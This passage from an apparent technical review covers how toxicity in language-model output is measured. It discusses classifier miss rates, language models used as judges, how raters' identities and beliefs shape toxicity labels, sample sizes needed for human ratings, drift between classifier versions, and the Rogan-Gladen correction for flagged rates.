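| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
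| ToxiGen (implicit, machine-written) | 75% / 1% | 33% / 6% | 52% / 7% | 64% / 16% | 36% / 39% |
| SBIC (implicit, written by people) | 55% / 22% | 53% / 9% | 25% / 13% | 42% / 32% | 22% / 50% |
| Civil Comments (explicit, long) | 21% / 3% | 26% / 17% | 8% / 8% | 28% / 20% | 2% / 58% |
| HateXplain (explicit, short) | 21% / 42% | 9% / 41% | 20% / 44% | 10% / 61% | 4% / 77% |

Every service missed a larger share of the toxic texts in each implicit dataset than in either explicit one. OpenAI's 33% miss rate on ToxiGen looks like a misprint, because its published accuracy of 70.3% implies that it missed about 54% of the toxic statements. Google's low miss rates don't show that its service recognizes toxic text well, because it flags so much. Given 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, half of them toxic, it flagged 385.

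The datasets differ in more than how explicit their toxicity is. Jigsaw built Perspective API for text like Civil Comments, which probably helped it on that dataset, and machine-written statements may be unusual in ways unrelated to subtlety. But people wrote the texts in SBIC, and Perspective API still missed 55% of the toxic ones.

A 75% miss rate is compatible with 98% agreement in the lowest score band mostly because of differences in prevalence, the share of texts that are toxic. When half of the statements are toxic, these error rates mean that about 43% of the statements Perspective API passes are toxic. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 1%, less than 0.8% of the texts it passes would be toxic.

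Even low scores can help distinguish implicitly toxic text from benign text. Most of the toxic statements in ToxiGen scored below the cut-off on Perspective API, but a randomly chosen toxic statement still scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one 83% of the time. Treating all scores below the cut-off as equally safe discards this information.

A model's safety rate is hard to interpret when the classifier misses much of the toxic text. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* had a detoxified version of GPT-2 continue prompts from ToxiGen, and reports a safety rate of 98.5%, the share of continuations that Perspective API scored below 0.5. If the classifier catches 24.6% of toxic continuations and wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless ones, as it did with ToxiGen's own statements, then about 1.3% of the continuations were toxic. If it catches the same share but wrongly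 flags none, about 6% were toxic.

ToxiREX, a 2026 dataset of Reddit threads in six languages, includes the context that most earlier datasets leave out. Native speakers labelled just under 3,000 comments after reading the preceding conversation. They recorded what each comment implied about its subject and whether the writer seemed to believe it, want it or intend it. A threat, for example, expresses an intention to put someone in a bad situation. Schouten and colleagues report that language models identified these implications better than chance but had a lot of room for improvement, and that many apparent disagreements between raters came from different but defensible readings of the same comment.

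ToxiREX cannot show how much toxicity a language model overlooks. To avoid labelling mostly harmless threads, the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to select the roughly 10% that it considered toxic. They assumed this would keep most of the toxic text because language models tend to flag too much. But any thread whose toxicity GPT-4o missed is absent from the data.

### Language models as judges

A language model can apply a written definition of toxicity and consider context, so it might do better than Perspective API on subtle cases. *RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 28 languages. Professional translators adapted 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to each language and culture. For most languages, the researchers added 50 to 100 prompts that could offend native speakers without containing profanity. Only about 24% of the toxic prompts contained a word from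 a standard list of toxic words, so word matching would miss most of them.

Three raters judged each text for overall toxicity on a five-point scale and for seven specific harms on three-point scales. De Wynter and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement between 1 and 3 more than one between 1 and 2. Pairs of human raters averaged 0.62. Of the ten language models tested, GPT-4 Turbo came closest, but its agreement with the raters' majority label averaged about 0.40, which is 0.22 lower. The real gap is probably larger, since a majority label is less noisy than one person's rating and should be easier to match.

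The models were good at recognising violence, sexual content and insults, but poor at recognising bias, identity attacks and microaggressions, which are subtle slights such as asking someone where they are "really" from. Human raters agreed with each other about equally well in all categories, so disagreement among raters does not explain why the models did worse on the subtle ones. The models tended to choose the lowest or highest rating, even though the middle one often suited harm that depended on context. As a result, they exaggerated some subtle harms and missed others.

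Those models date from May 2024 or earlier, and newer ones seem to do better. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (Joh, Li and Hemsley, 2025) tested two small models on the English part of RTP-LX. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.77 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano and 0.72 for Google's Gemma3-4B. These correlations are not comparable with the kappas, and they cover obvious and subtle toxicity together.

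In November 2026, *Anti-AI in the Wild* compared eight language models with human labels on 766 Reddit posts about AI, 112 of them toxic. The models worked from Perspective API's definition of toxicity, with extra rules for borderline cases. Five of them show the range of results:

| Model | Flags that were correct | Toxic posts found | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73% | 79% | 0.72 |
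| Qwen3-235B | 61% | 89% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50% | 98% | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 74% | 0.54 |
| GLM-4-32B | 73% | 38% | 0.45 |

GPT-5.4-mini, the best model, had a kappa of 0.72, and the three human raters had a kappa of 0.69 among themselves. It is reasonable to conclude that the model is in the human range, but not that it equals a human rater, because the two figures are not directly comparable. The human figure covers only the half of the sample from communities that argue about AI, where toxicity was common. The model's figure covers both halves and measures agreement with labels that the raters had settled by discussion. The posts were also sampled at random, not selected for subtle toxicity.

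Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 caught a high share of the hate speech in ordinary tweets only by also wrongly flagging very many other tweets. Hate speech is far rarer in ordinary tweets than toxicity was in these Reddit posts.

None of these comparisons reports agreement separately for texts that Perspective API scores near zero, so it is unknown how well language models find the toxic texts among them. A model like GPT-5-mini could still be useful for a first pass. If its error rates on the Reddit posts held for the 950 low-scoring outputs in the example, it would flag about 175 of them, including nearly all of the 19 toxic ones, and people could read only the flagged texts. Its error rates would probably be higher, though, because toxic texts with low scores are likely to be harder to recognise than toxic posts in general.

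## How raters' identities and beliefs change toxicity ratings

Whether a low-scoring text counts as toxic also depends on who rates it. When one rater in five calls a text toxic and the others don't, that rater may have made a mistake, read an unclear text differently, or applied a different standard. Unlike a mistake, a different standard means that some readers do find the text toxic, and more careful labelling won't remove the disagreement.

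### Error, ambiguity and different standards

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, trace disagreements about online toxicity to differences between raters, problems with the text, unclear instructions and randomness. They call disagreement reducible if it shrinks when raters get more time, more context or relevant expertise. For example, some crowdworkers pretend to live in the United States to get better-paid tasks and then misunderstand American expressions. The remaining disagreement is irreducible because it comes from raters' opinions and stays the same however much information they have.

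Raters can disagree about an ambiguous text because they lack information or because they hold different views. Welbl and colleagues gave their raters no guidance on whether to count quoted insults or satire as toxic, and some raters may not have known that certain slurs have friendly uses. Clearer instructions and more background would settle some of these cases. But two people who both know that a slur has a friendly use can still disagree about whether a language model should write it. Welbl and colleagues say ratings can also differ on sarcasm and political discontent. They also suggest that historical inequalities could make disadvantaged groups more tolerant of offensive speech, in which case the people a text insults might flag it less often than others do.

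Schouten and colleagues tried to sort real disagreements by cause. For part of the English data in ToxiREX, three raters went back over every mismatch in their descriptions of what a comment implied and put it in one of five categories:

- **Error**: at least one rater made a mistake.
- **Orthogonal**: the answers differ, but all of them are correct.
- **Conditional**: the mismatch follows automatically from an earlier one.
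- **Subjective**: the raters read the comment differently, and each reading is valid.
- **Disjunct**: none of the other categories fits, usually because a rater rejects another's reading.

One comment speculated that Turkey's turn towards Islam explained why people were calling the 2023 earthquake a punishment from God. One rater recorded harm to Muslim Turks, while others recorded that President Erdoğan or his government had behaved badly. The comment implies both, so the raters' answers differed but did not contradict each other.

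The three raters gave identical answers for only 34% of comments when asked whether an implication concerned the past, present or future. Their disagreements were errors for 4% of comments, orthogonal for 38% (a few of them combined with errors), subjective for 19% and disjunct for 4%. For every question, identical answers, corrected errors and orthogonal answers together covered at least 72% of comments.

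These figures don't show how much of the disagreement over whether a text is toxic comes from error. They cover 47 of the 499 English comments, and the raters had already agreed that all 47 contained a toxic implication. The raters' chance-corrected agreement on whether an English comment might be toxic at all was only 0.35. They also judged their own disagreements after seeing each other's answers, which may have made them generous.

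### Separating slips from stable opinions

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much raters would still disagree if each always gave their *primary label*, the one they would choose most often if asked about the same text many times. Any other label is a flip, whether it comes from a misclick, a misunderstanding or a momentary change of mind.

The flip rate f can be estimated by asking people the same question twice. A rater's two answers differ when exactly one of them is a flip:

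share of raters who contradict themselves = 2f(1 − f)

In the data from Jigsaw's public toxicity competition, the average flip rate was 12.2%, which means raters would contradict themselves about 21% of the time.

Let q be the share of people whose primary label is "toxic". The observed share p includes people who hold that view and don't flip, plus people who hold the opposite view and do:

p = (1 − f)q + f(1 − q), so q = (p − f)/(1 − 2f)

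If the corrected share q is negative, the method sets it to 0. With a flip rate of 12.2%, a comment that 40% of raters call toxic has a corrected share of 37%. A share of 20% becomes 10%, and a share of 10% becomes 0. Gordon and colleagues then draw at least ten labels per comment from the corrected shares and test the classifier against each label, instead of against a single majority label as in an ordinary test.

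Few datasets include enough repeated questions to measure the flip rate f for each text. Gordon and colleagues therefore group texts by how divided the raters are and pool the repeated questions within each group. When a dataset has no repeats, they predict each rater's labels from those of similar raters and treat the prediction errors as flips. On the Jigsaw data, this gave an average flip rate of 16.3%, compared with 12.2% from repeated questions, so the estimate depends on the method.

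The correction makes toxicity classifiers look much worse. The best models on the Jigsaw task had an ROC AUC of about 0.95, meaning they scored a toxic comment above a non-toxic one about 95% of the time. Gordon and colleagues calculated that a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's verdict would have an ROC AUC of only 0.73 against the corrected labels. Scores for object recognition barely changed, because people rarely disagree about what is in a photograph.

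A ROC AUC of 0.73 is the best possible only for classifiers that answer yes or no, although Gordon and colleagues describe it as the limit for any classifier. Suppose that 10 of 100 comments are toxic to 60% of people, 30 are toxic to 30%, and 60 are toxic to nobody. A classifier that gives the majority's verdict on each comment has a ROC AUC of 0.68, while one that gives the exact share of people who find it toxic reaches 0.89. Perspective API gives graded scores, so the 0.73 limit does not apply to it. The limit is still relevant to anyone who applies a cut-off to those scores, because when people disagree about a comment, some will disagree with any decision about it.

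For low-scoring texts, the result depends heavily on the flip rate. If one rater in ten objects, the corrected share of objectors is 0 with a flip rate of 12.2% but 5.6% with a flip rate of 5%. People probably flip less on texts that look plainly harmless, so using the average flip rate for all comments could erase real objections. The formula also assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions. If tired raters mostly click "not toxic", their mistakes hide objections and the correction hides even more.

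### Beliefs about racism

Stable differences between raters matter more if they follow a pattern, because a study that recruits mostly one kind of rater will then get a skewed result. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) looked for such patterns in two online studies of Americans. In one study, 641 people rated how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were: five prejudiced against Black people, five in African American English (AAE) and five that contained swearwords but insulted no group. They then answered questions about their politics and their attitudes to race, free speech and tradition.

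For the anti-Black posts, beliefs had strong correlations with the ratings:

| Characteristic of the rater | Correlation with offensiveness ratings | Correlation with racism ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Support for freedom of offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative rather than liberal | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | −0.24 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |
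| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Racist beliefs therefore account for about a quarter of the variation between people in how offensive they found these posts, and a third of the variation in how racist they found them. This may be partly because the scale for racist beliefs and the ratings measure the same opinion. The scale includes denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts states that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. People who agree with the post will score high on the scale and are unlikely to call the post racist.

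Demographic differences were smaller. On the five-point offensiveness scale, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. Women rated these posts about a third of a standard deviation more offensive than men did.

Associations were much weaker for the posts in AAE. The correlation between racist beliefs and racism ratings was only 0.09. No belief or identity was significantly associated with offensiveness ratings, although Sap and colleagues had expected white participants to find these posts more offensive than Black participants did. For the posts with swearwords, people with traditional values gave higher offensiveness ratings (a correlation of 0.25), as did conservatives (0.17).

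The other study more closely followed how researchers usually build toxicity datasets. It had 571 posts and 173 raters, with six people rating each post: two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants. People with stronger racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but raters' politics, gender and race were not significantly associated with those ratings. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. The gap in racism ratings was larger for posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed.

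Sap and colleagues also compared these ratings with Perspective API's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them. For AAE posts, the scores were closer to women's ratings than to men's, by 0.22. They were also closer to white raters' ratings than to Black raters', by 0.08, but this gap was not statistically significant.

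Sap and colleagues conclude that the classifier underestimates anti-Black toxicity in the same way as people with racist beliefs, but their evidence is weak. They describe the analysis as a pilot, and the difference between the correlations for raters high in racist beliefs (0.29) and low in them (0.17) narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.056). A correlation also can't show whether the classifier's scores are too low. And if raters low in racist beliefs rated nearly every anti-Black post as very racist, their correlation would be weaker because their ratings varied so little.

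### Specialised pools of raters

Goyal and colleagues compared groups of raters on far more texts. They formed three pools in the United States: people who identify as African American, people who identify as LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who identify as neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. To get enough relevant comments, they drew two-thirds of them from those that mention African American or LGBTQ people.

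On a four-point scale, the control pool's average rating differed by at least one point from the African American pool's for 12.4% of comments and from the LGBTQ pool's for 12.5%. The differences went in both directions about equally often, so they nearly cancelled out. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.96 times the LGBTQ pool's, which was a statistically significant difference, and 0.99 times the African American pool's, which was not. The pools differed more about threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.82 times the LGBTQ pool's and 0.71 times the African American pool's.

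The rater pools disagreed sharply on some comments. One commenter wrote that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called this toxic, but none of the five control raters did, and Perspective API scored it 0.38. Another commenter feared for the gay members of their family. Four of the five control raters called that toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did.

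A study of this size will also produce large gaps by chance. If a population is evenly split between "toxic" and "not toxic" on a comment, two random groups of five people from it will differ by at least one point about 11% of the time. Chance gaps are less frequent on most comments because they are less divisive, though some raters also choose "very toxic", which makes such gaps more likely. The individual ratings are public, so one could find out how much of the 12.4% is due to identity by shuffling the 15 ratings of each comment among the three pools many times and counting the large gaps that remain.

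Among comments on which the pools' average ratings differed by at least a point, 71% mentioned an identity group, compared with about 50% of those on which the averages were equal. This is consistent with raters' identities shaping their ratings. But raters within every pool may also disagree more about comments that mention identity, and such disagreement makes chance gaps between the pools' averages more likely.

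Recruitment may also have hidden real differences. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of a screening test correctly, and the recruiting company chose the highest scorers. The test left out ambiguous examples about the groups in the study, but it still favoured people who shared the researchers' general standard of toxicity.

The model trained on the LGBTQ pool's ratings did best on HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detection, with a ROC AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control pool's model and 0.71 for the African American pool's. On ordinary comments from the Civil Comments dataset, the order reversed, and the LGBTQ pool's model did worst.

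### Group members and outsiders

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) took posts about eight groups from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements, and added invented conversations around some of them. Six people rated each of the resulting 6,822 posts, three from the group the post discussed and three from outside it. Group members and outsiders disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases.

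Overall, raters who didn't belong to the group a post was about called posts toxic more often than members did. They gave higher toxicity ratings than members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. A study that replaced these outsiders with group members would therefore find less toxicity in some posts and more in others.

Chance explains part of the 27.5%, since three people are a small sample. If each post seemed toxic to one person in four, two random groups of three would reach opposite majority verdicts 26% of the time. But chance does not explain why outsiders consistently gave higher ratings to posts about some groups, and Suvarna and colleagues found statistically significant differences between members' and outsiders' ratings.

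The wording of the question may explain some of the gap. Raters had to judge whether a post would be toxic *to the group it discusses*. Members of that group could use their own reactions, while outsiders had to guess how members would react. If outsiders leaned toward "toxic" when unsure, they would give higher ratings even if their own standards were no stricter.

Existing moderation systems matched the group members' judgments on only 63.6% of posts on average. About 40% of the posts were toxic, so labeling every post harmless would have been right about 60% of the time.

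### Odds ratios from a large survey

The survey by Kumar and colleagues is large enough to separate many characteristics from one another. They modelled the odds that a person would rate a random comment at least "moderately toxic", holding that person's other recorded traits constant:

| Rater, and comparison group | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Religion very important, compared with not important | 1.84* |
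| LGBTQ+, compared with not LGBTQ+ | 1.64* |
| Past target of toxic content, compared with never a target | 1.48* |
| Parent, compared with non-parent | 1.33* |
| Aged 18–24, compared with 35–44 | 1.24* |
| Racial or ethnic minority, compared with non-minority | 1.13* |
| Conservative, compared with liberal | 1.02 |
| Woman, compared with man | 0.95 |
| Has witnessed toxic content, compared with has not | 0.78* |

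An asterisk marks the results that are statistically significant at the 1% level.

An odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities, and its practical effect depends on the starting point. This table converts three of them:

| Chance that the comparison group finds a comment toxic | LGBTQ+ | Religion very important | Past target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 3.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| 20% | 29% | 32% | 27% |
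| 50% | 62% | 65% | 60% |

The figures for past experiences may be skewed because participants answered those questions after rating the comments. Someone who had just called several comments toxic may have been more likely to remember being a target. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people who often witness abuse become desensitised to it, but the survey can't distinguish this from a difference in what people count as abuse.

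The survey found no significant effect for gender or for conservative politics, which is informative because it had thousands of participants in each of these groups. Only 1% of participants were non-binary, too few for a firm conclusion. The 641 people who rated 15 posts for Sap and colleagues did differ strongly by politics, but the two results are compatible. Conservatives gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts and higher ratings to posts with swearwords. These differences could cancel out over a broad mix of comments, so a null result for comments in general doesn't rule out large differences on a particular kind of text.

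### Groups and individuals

Even a well-measured difference between groups may be little help in predicting one rater's judgments. Kumar and colleagues tested this by adjusting Perspective API's cut-off to match which comments people said they wanted to see. A single cut-off for everybody gave an accuracy of 0.37. A separate cut-off for each age group raised accuracy by 20.6%, the largest gain for any demographic characteristic. Separate cut-offs by gender raised it by 7.5%, those by politics or LGBTQ+ status did not improve it, and those by race lowered it slightly. A separate cut-off for each person raised average accuracy to 0.68, an improvement of 86% by their calculation.

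The gain from personal cut-offs is probably much smaller than it looks. The shared cut-off had a precision of 0.35 and an accuracy of 0.37, which implies that it flagged nearly every comment. Kumar and colleagues had chosen it to maximise the F1 score, which ignores harmless comments that the classifier correctly passes. Flagging nothing would have been right about 65% of the time, almost as often as the personal cut-offs. Each personal cut-off was also fitted to about 20 comments, and Kumar and colleagues describe no test on other comments rated by the same person. A cut-off fitted to so few comments will look more accurate on them than on new ones. This bias is small for the shared cut-off because it was fitted to ratings from thousands of people.

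Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used the same survey data to train models that predict each person's rating. A model that used only the text was off by an average of 0.88 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Adding the rater's demographic characteristics helped as much as adding their answers about online habits, experiences and opinions. Either one cut the error to 0.79, and both together cut it to 0.69, which is 22% lower than with the text alone.

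The combined result may partly reflect recognition of individual raters. Fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of answers belonged to more than one person, so a full set usually identifies a single rater. Giving the model of Fleisig and colleagues explicit rater numbers made its predictions worse, which suggests that it was poor at using such information. *Jury Learning*, a 2022 system that they use for comparison, used it better. Its error on the same data was 0.81 with the text and demographics, and 0.61 when it could also link each rating to a particular person. This suggests that a person's own past ratings add a good deal of information beyond their demographic group.

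Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested how well 15 algorithms predicted individual raters' answers in 46 datasets of subjective judgments, including hate speech, politeness and sentiment. The algorithms did worse on raters who often disagreed with others. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 2.5% of the squared width of the rating scale, or 0.4 on a five-point scale. The algorithms did not do significantly worse on raters who had supplied few ratings than on those who had supplied many.

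This is a serious limitation for low-scoring texts, where the raters of interest are those who object to something that nearly everyone else finds acceptable. The algorithms predict these raters worst, so simulated ratings are a poor substitute for asking people.

### Whether identity matters most at low scores

None of these studies reports group differences separately for each range of toxicity scores. The closest evidence, from Goyal and colleagues, suggests that group differences are less common when toxicity is low. Among comments on which the African American and control pools differed by at least one point, 4.5% were toxic by the African American pool's average rating and 7.2% by the control pool's. Among comments on which the two pools agreed closely, both figures were 2.3%. Toxic comments were therefore two to three times as common where the pools differed. The comparison with the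 LGBTQ pool gave a similar result.

More than 92% of the comments that sharply divided the pools were non-toxic by either pool's average. Toxic comments were more likely to divide the pools, but non-toxic comments were far more numerous. The non-toxic comments did not necessarily have low classifier scores, since the researchers deliberately drew 30% of their sample from comments scoring above 0.6.

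Whether identity matters more at low scores also depends on how one measures the difference. Suppose the odds ratio of 1.64 for LGBTQ+ raters is the same for all texts. If half of other raters find a comment toxic, LGBTQ+ raters are 12 percentage points more likely to find it toxic, a relative increase of 24%. If 2% of other raters find it toxic, the gap shrinks to 1.2 points, but the relative increase is 62%. Identity would matter more at low scores in a stronger sense only if the odds ratio itself rose as scores fell.

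Raters' identities may affect their ratings even when toxicity scores are low, because a politely worded stereotype can score low and still offend the people it describes. Suvarna and colleagues used ToxiGen statements, most of whose toxic examples fall below Perspective API's cut-off, and found clear differences between the ratings of group members and outsiders. But the statements are machine-written and all concern minorities or women, and about 40% are toxic, so they do not resemble the low-scoring output of a detoxified model. Most of that output may be about subjects that no group has reason to rate differently.

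For online comments, existing data could settle the question. The public dataset from Kumar and colleagues includes about 5,400 comments that score below 0.1, each with five ratings. LGBTQ+ people made up 16% of the participants, so they probably gave several thousand of those ratings. Even 3,000 would be enough to detect a rise from 2% to 3.2%. A researcher could calculate the odds ratios separately for each score band and see whether they are larger in the lower bands. The data from Goyal and colleagues could provide a further check, because the comments come from Civil Comments, for which Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective API's scores.

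Comparing how different groups rate detoxified models' outputs would require new ratings. A study would have to sample low-scoring outputs at random, recruit similar numbers of people from each group, and ask some of them to rate the same text again after a delay. Without the repeat ratings, an objection rate of 2% could be due entirely to raters' mistakes. The study would need about 2,600 ratings from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 2% and 3.2%. For texts scoring below 0.25, Welbl and colleagues planned only about 315 ratings per model from all raters combined.

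## What a claim of further toxicity reduction has to show

Suppose a developer changes a model that already scores low for toxicity, tests it again, and finds that the classifier flags even fewer of its outputs. The claim that the model has become less toxic, and is better for it, then rests on five premises:

1. The fall is larger than sampling error.
2. The same version of the classifier scored both models.
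3. The model writes fewer toxic texts, not just fewer harmless texts that the classifier misjudges.
4. The claim names the people whose standard of toxicity it uses.
5. The model lost nothing of value.

### Sampling error

Automatic tests are usually large enough to detect small reductions in the share of text a classifier flags. The full RealToxicityPrompts test scores about 2.5 million continuations per model. If the classifier flags 0.04% of them, the margin of error is about 0.0025 percentage points, so a fall to 0.03% would be well outside it. This calculation assumes the continuations are independent, but continuations of the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so the real margin is wider. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, handles a similar problem by resampling whole test items and keeping the two models' results on each item together.

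Human ratings are a different matter. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about this many randomly chosen texts:

texts per model = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

| Share of texts toxic to raters, before | After | Texts per model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

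Each time the rate of toxic outputs falls tenfold, confirming a further halving takes about ten times as many rated outputs. Finding no toxic outputs in a small sample is not enough. If 1% of a model's outputs are toxic, a random sample of 300 will contain none about 5% of the time, so finding none in 300 shows only that the rate is probably below about 1%.

A larger sample measures the classifier's flagged rate more precisely, but it doesn't correct the classifier's errors. Human ratings are therefore still necessary, even when the classifier has scored an enormous number of texts.

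### Paired comparisons

Some studies ask raters to pick the less toxic of two texts, which takes fewer ratings than counting toxic texts. In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) steered GPT-2 with two other versions of it, one trained further on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. At each step, the method favours words to which the non-toxic model gives a higher probability than the toxic one does. Three crowdworkers compared each of 240 pairs of continuations, all from non-toxic prompts. They judged the steered text less toxic 10% more often than they judged GPT-2's text less toxic.

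*Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) tested AURA, a method that finds neurons (single units in the network) whose activity separates toxic comments from non-toxic ones and turns each neuron down in proportion to how well it separates them. Seven models continued 100 prompts each, half of them toxic, with and without AURA, and five people compared each pair of continuations. On average, they judged the text with AURA less toxic in 35% of pairs, more toxic in 14%, and equally toxic in the rest.

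The published significance test for AURA checks only whether the three answers were equally common, not whether raters chose "less toxic" more often than "more toxic". Comparing those two answers gives a clear result for six of the seven models. For GPT-2 XL, the split was 28% to 23%, which could easily be chance.

Both studies started with models far more toxic than a heavily detoxified one. Liu and colleagues used steering to cut GPT-2's probability of toxicity on non-toxic prompts from 0.52 to 0.13. The models that Suau and colleagues used began between 0.23 and 0.30 on non-toxic prompts and between 0.70 and 0.75 on toxic ones, as measured by a different classifier. The most detoxified version that Welbl and colleagues tested was already at 0.01 on non-toxic prompts and 0.08 on toxic ones.

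At such low levels, few of the pairs that raters compare contain toxic text. If the toxic share fell from 1% to 0.5%, at most 1.5% of pairs would contain a toxic text, or about ten pairs in 700. Raters might still prefer one text over the other in many of the remaining pairs. GPT-2's score of 0.52 implies that the classifier flagged roughly 3% of its continuations, which seems too few to explain the raters' preference for the steered text. The raters were probably also reacting to differences between texts that the classifier counts as non-toxic. Welbl and colleagues warn that comparisons can emphasise minor changes to text that was already non-toxic.

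Human checks from 2026 also start from high toxicity. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* used attack prompts written to draw unsafe replies. *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (2026) had 31 people compare the same 60 pairs of detoxified rewrites of hateful or offensive texts, in random order and without knowing which method had produced which rewrite. The paper treats people's preferences and its automatic metric's results as different quantities. That caution is justified, because one method's automatic win rate ranged from 26.7% to 34.3% across samples of 30 to 300 texts.

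New methods often claim modest gains over earlier ones. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 5.34% greater toxicity reduction than the methods it was compared with. If a gain of about that size meant 20% of outputs were toxic instead of 25%, raters would have to judge about 1,100 texts per method to confirm it.

### The same version of the classifier

A toxicity score can fall even though the text has not changed. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the published outputs of UDDIA, a detoxification method that was only a few months old. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, a relative drop of 29%, because Jigsaw had updated Perspective API. Anyone who scored a new method with the updated classifier and compared it with UDDIA's old figure could have claimed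 a large improvement for a method that was no better.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that had been running for about six months. The flagged rate changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd.

The scores of the least toxic models hardly moved between versions, but the differences between these models are also small, so even slight changes can reorder them. One Cohere model went from 1.9% to 1.8% and another from 1.7% to 1.8%, which reversed their order. Neither order meant much, because HELM used five continuations of each of 1,000 prompts, and with 5,000 continuations the margin of error on 1.8% is at least 0.4 percentage points.

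Studies that rescore only the continuations make a subtler mistake: they leave the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts sorted into toxic and non-toxic by their 2020 scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts as well, the models' measured toxicity went up again, especially for toxic prompts. Fewer prompts counted as toxic by the newer standard, and those that did were presumably the most toxic.

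After Perspective API closes, researchers can compare a new model with an old one only if they have the old model's saved outputs and score both sets with another classifier. Suau and colleagues had already switched to an open classifier because Jigsaw could change Perspective API without notice. They tested seven and chose the one that agreed best with Perspective API (kappa = 0.66), but it flagged 41.2% of their test texts, compared with Perspective API's 55.7%. Switching classifiers between two measurements could therefore look like a 26% fall in toxicity.

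### Fewer toxic texts or fewer false positives

The flagged rate mixes correct flags with mistakes:

flagged rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Sensitivity is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless texts that it passes. Suppose that sensitivity is 80%, specificity is 98% and 0.5% of a model's outputs are toxic. This is what happens in 100,000 outputs when the model changes in different ways:

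| | Toxic texts | Toxic texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Flagged rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 500 | 400 | 1,990 | 2.39% |
| Half as many toxic texts | 250 | 200 | 1,995 | 2.20% |
| No toxic texts | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2.00% |
| Half as many false positives | 500 | 400 | 995 | 1.40% |

Halving the true toxicity barely changes the flagged rate, but halving the false positives cuts it by 42% without making the model any less toxic. A model that never writes anything toxic would therefore have a higher flagged rate than one that has only stopped using words the classifier misjudges, such as the names of identity groups.

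The 98% figure underestimates the classifier's specificity on detoxified text. The classifier flagged only about 0.04% of the continuations from Welbl and colleagues' most detoxified version on non-toxic prompts, so it must have passed at least 99.96% of the harmless ones. Even with so few flags, the problem remains if most of them are mistakes. If 30 of the 40 flags in 100,000 texts are mistakes, halving the toxic texts removes 5 flags and halving the mistakes removes 15. Human raters did judge most of the high-scoring texts from heavily detoxified versions to be false positives.

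### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, it comes from solving the equation above for prevalence:

prevalence = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the original model, this gives (0.0239 − 0.02)/0.78, or 0.5%, and for the model with half as many toxic texts, it gives 0.25%. Both are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language models that grade other models' answers, and shows that uncorrected rates are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. With the error rates in the example, the switch occurs at a prevalence of 9.1%, so the flagged rate overstates the toxicity of any model below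 that.

The correction fails in the last row of the table, where specificity has risen to 99%. A developer who measured specificity on the original model and still assumes 98% gets (0.01395 − 0.02)/0.78, or −0.8%, which is impossible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction in a study of scientific peer review, sets such results to zero. Under that rule, the developer would report that toxicity had fallen from 0.5% to 0%, even though it had not changed.

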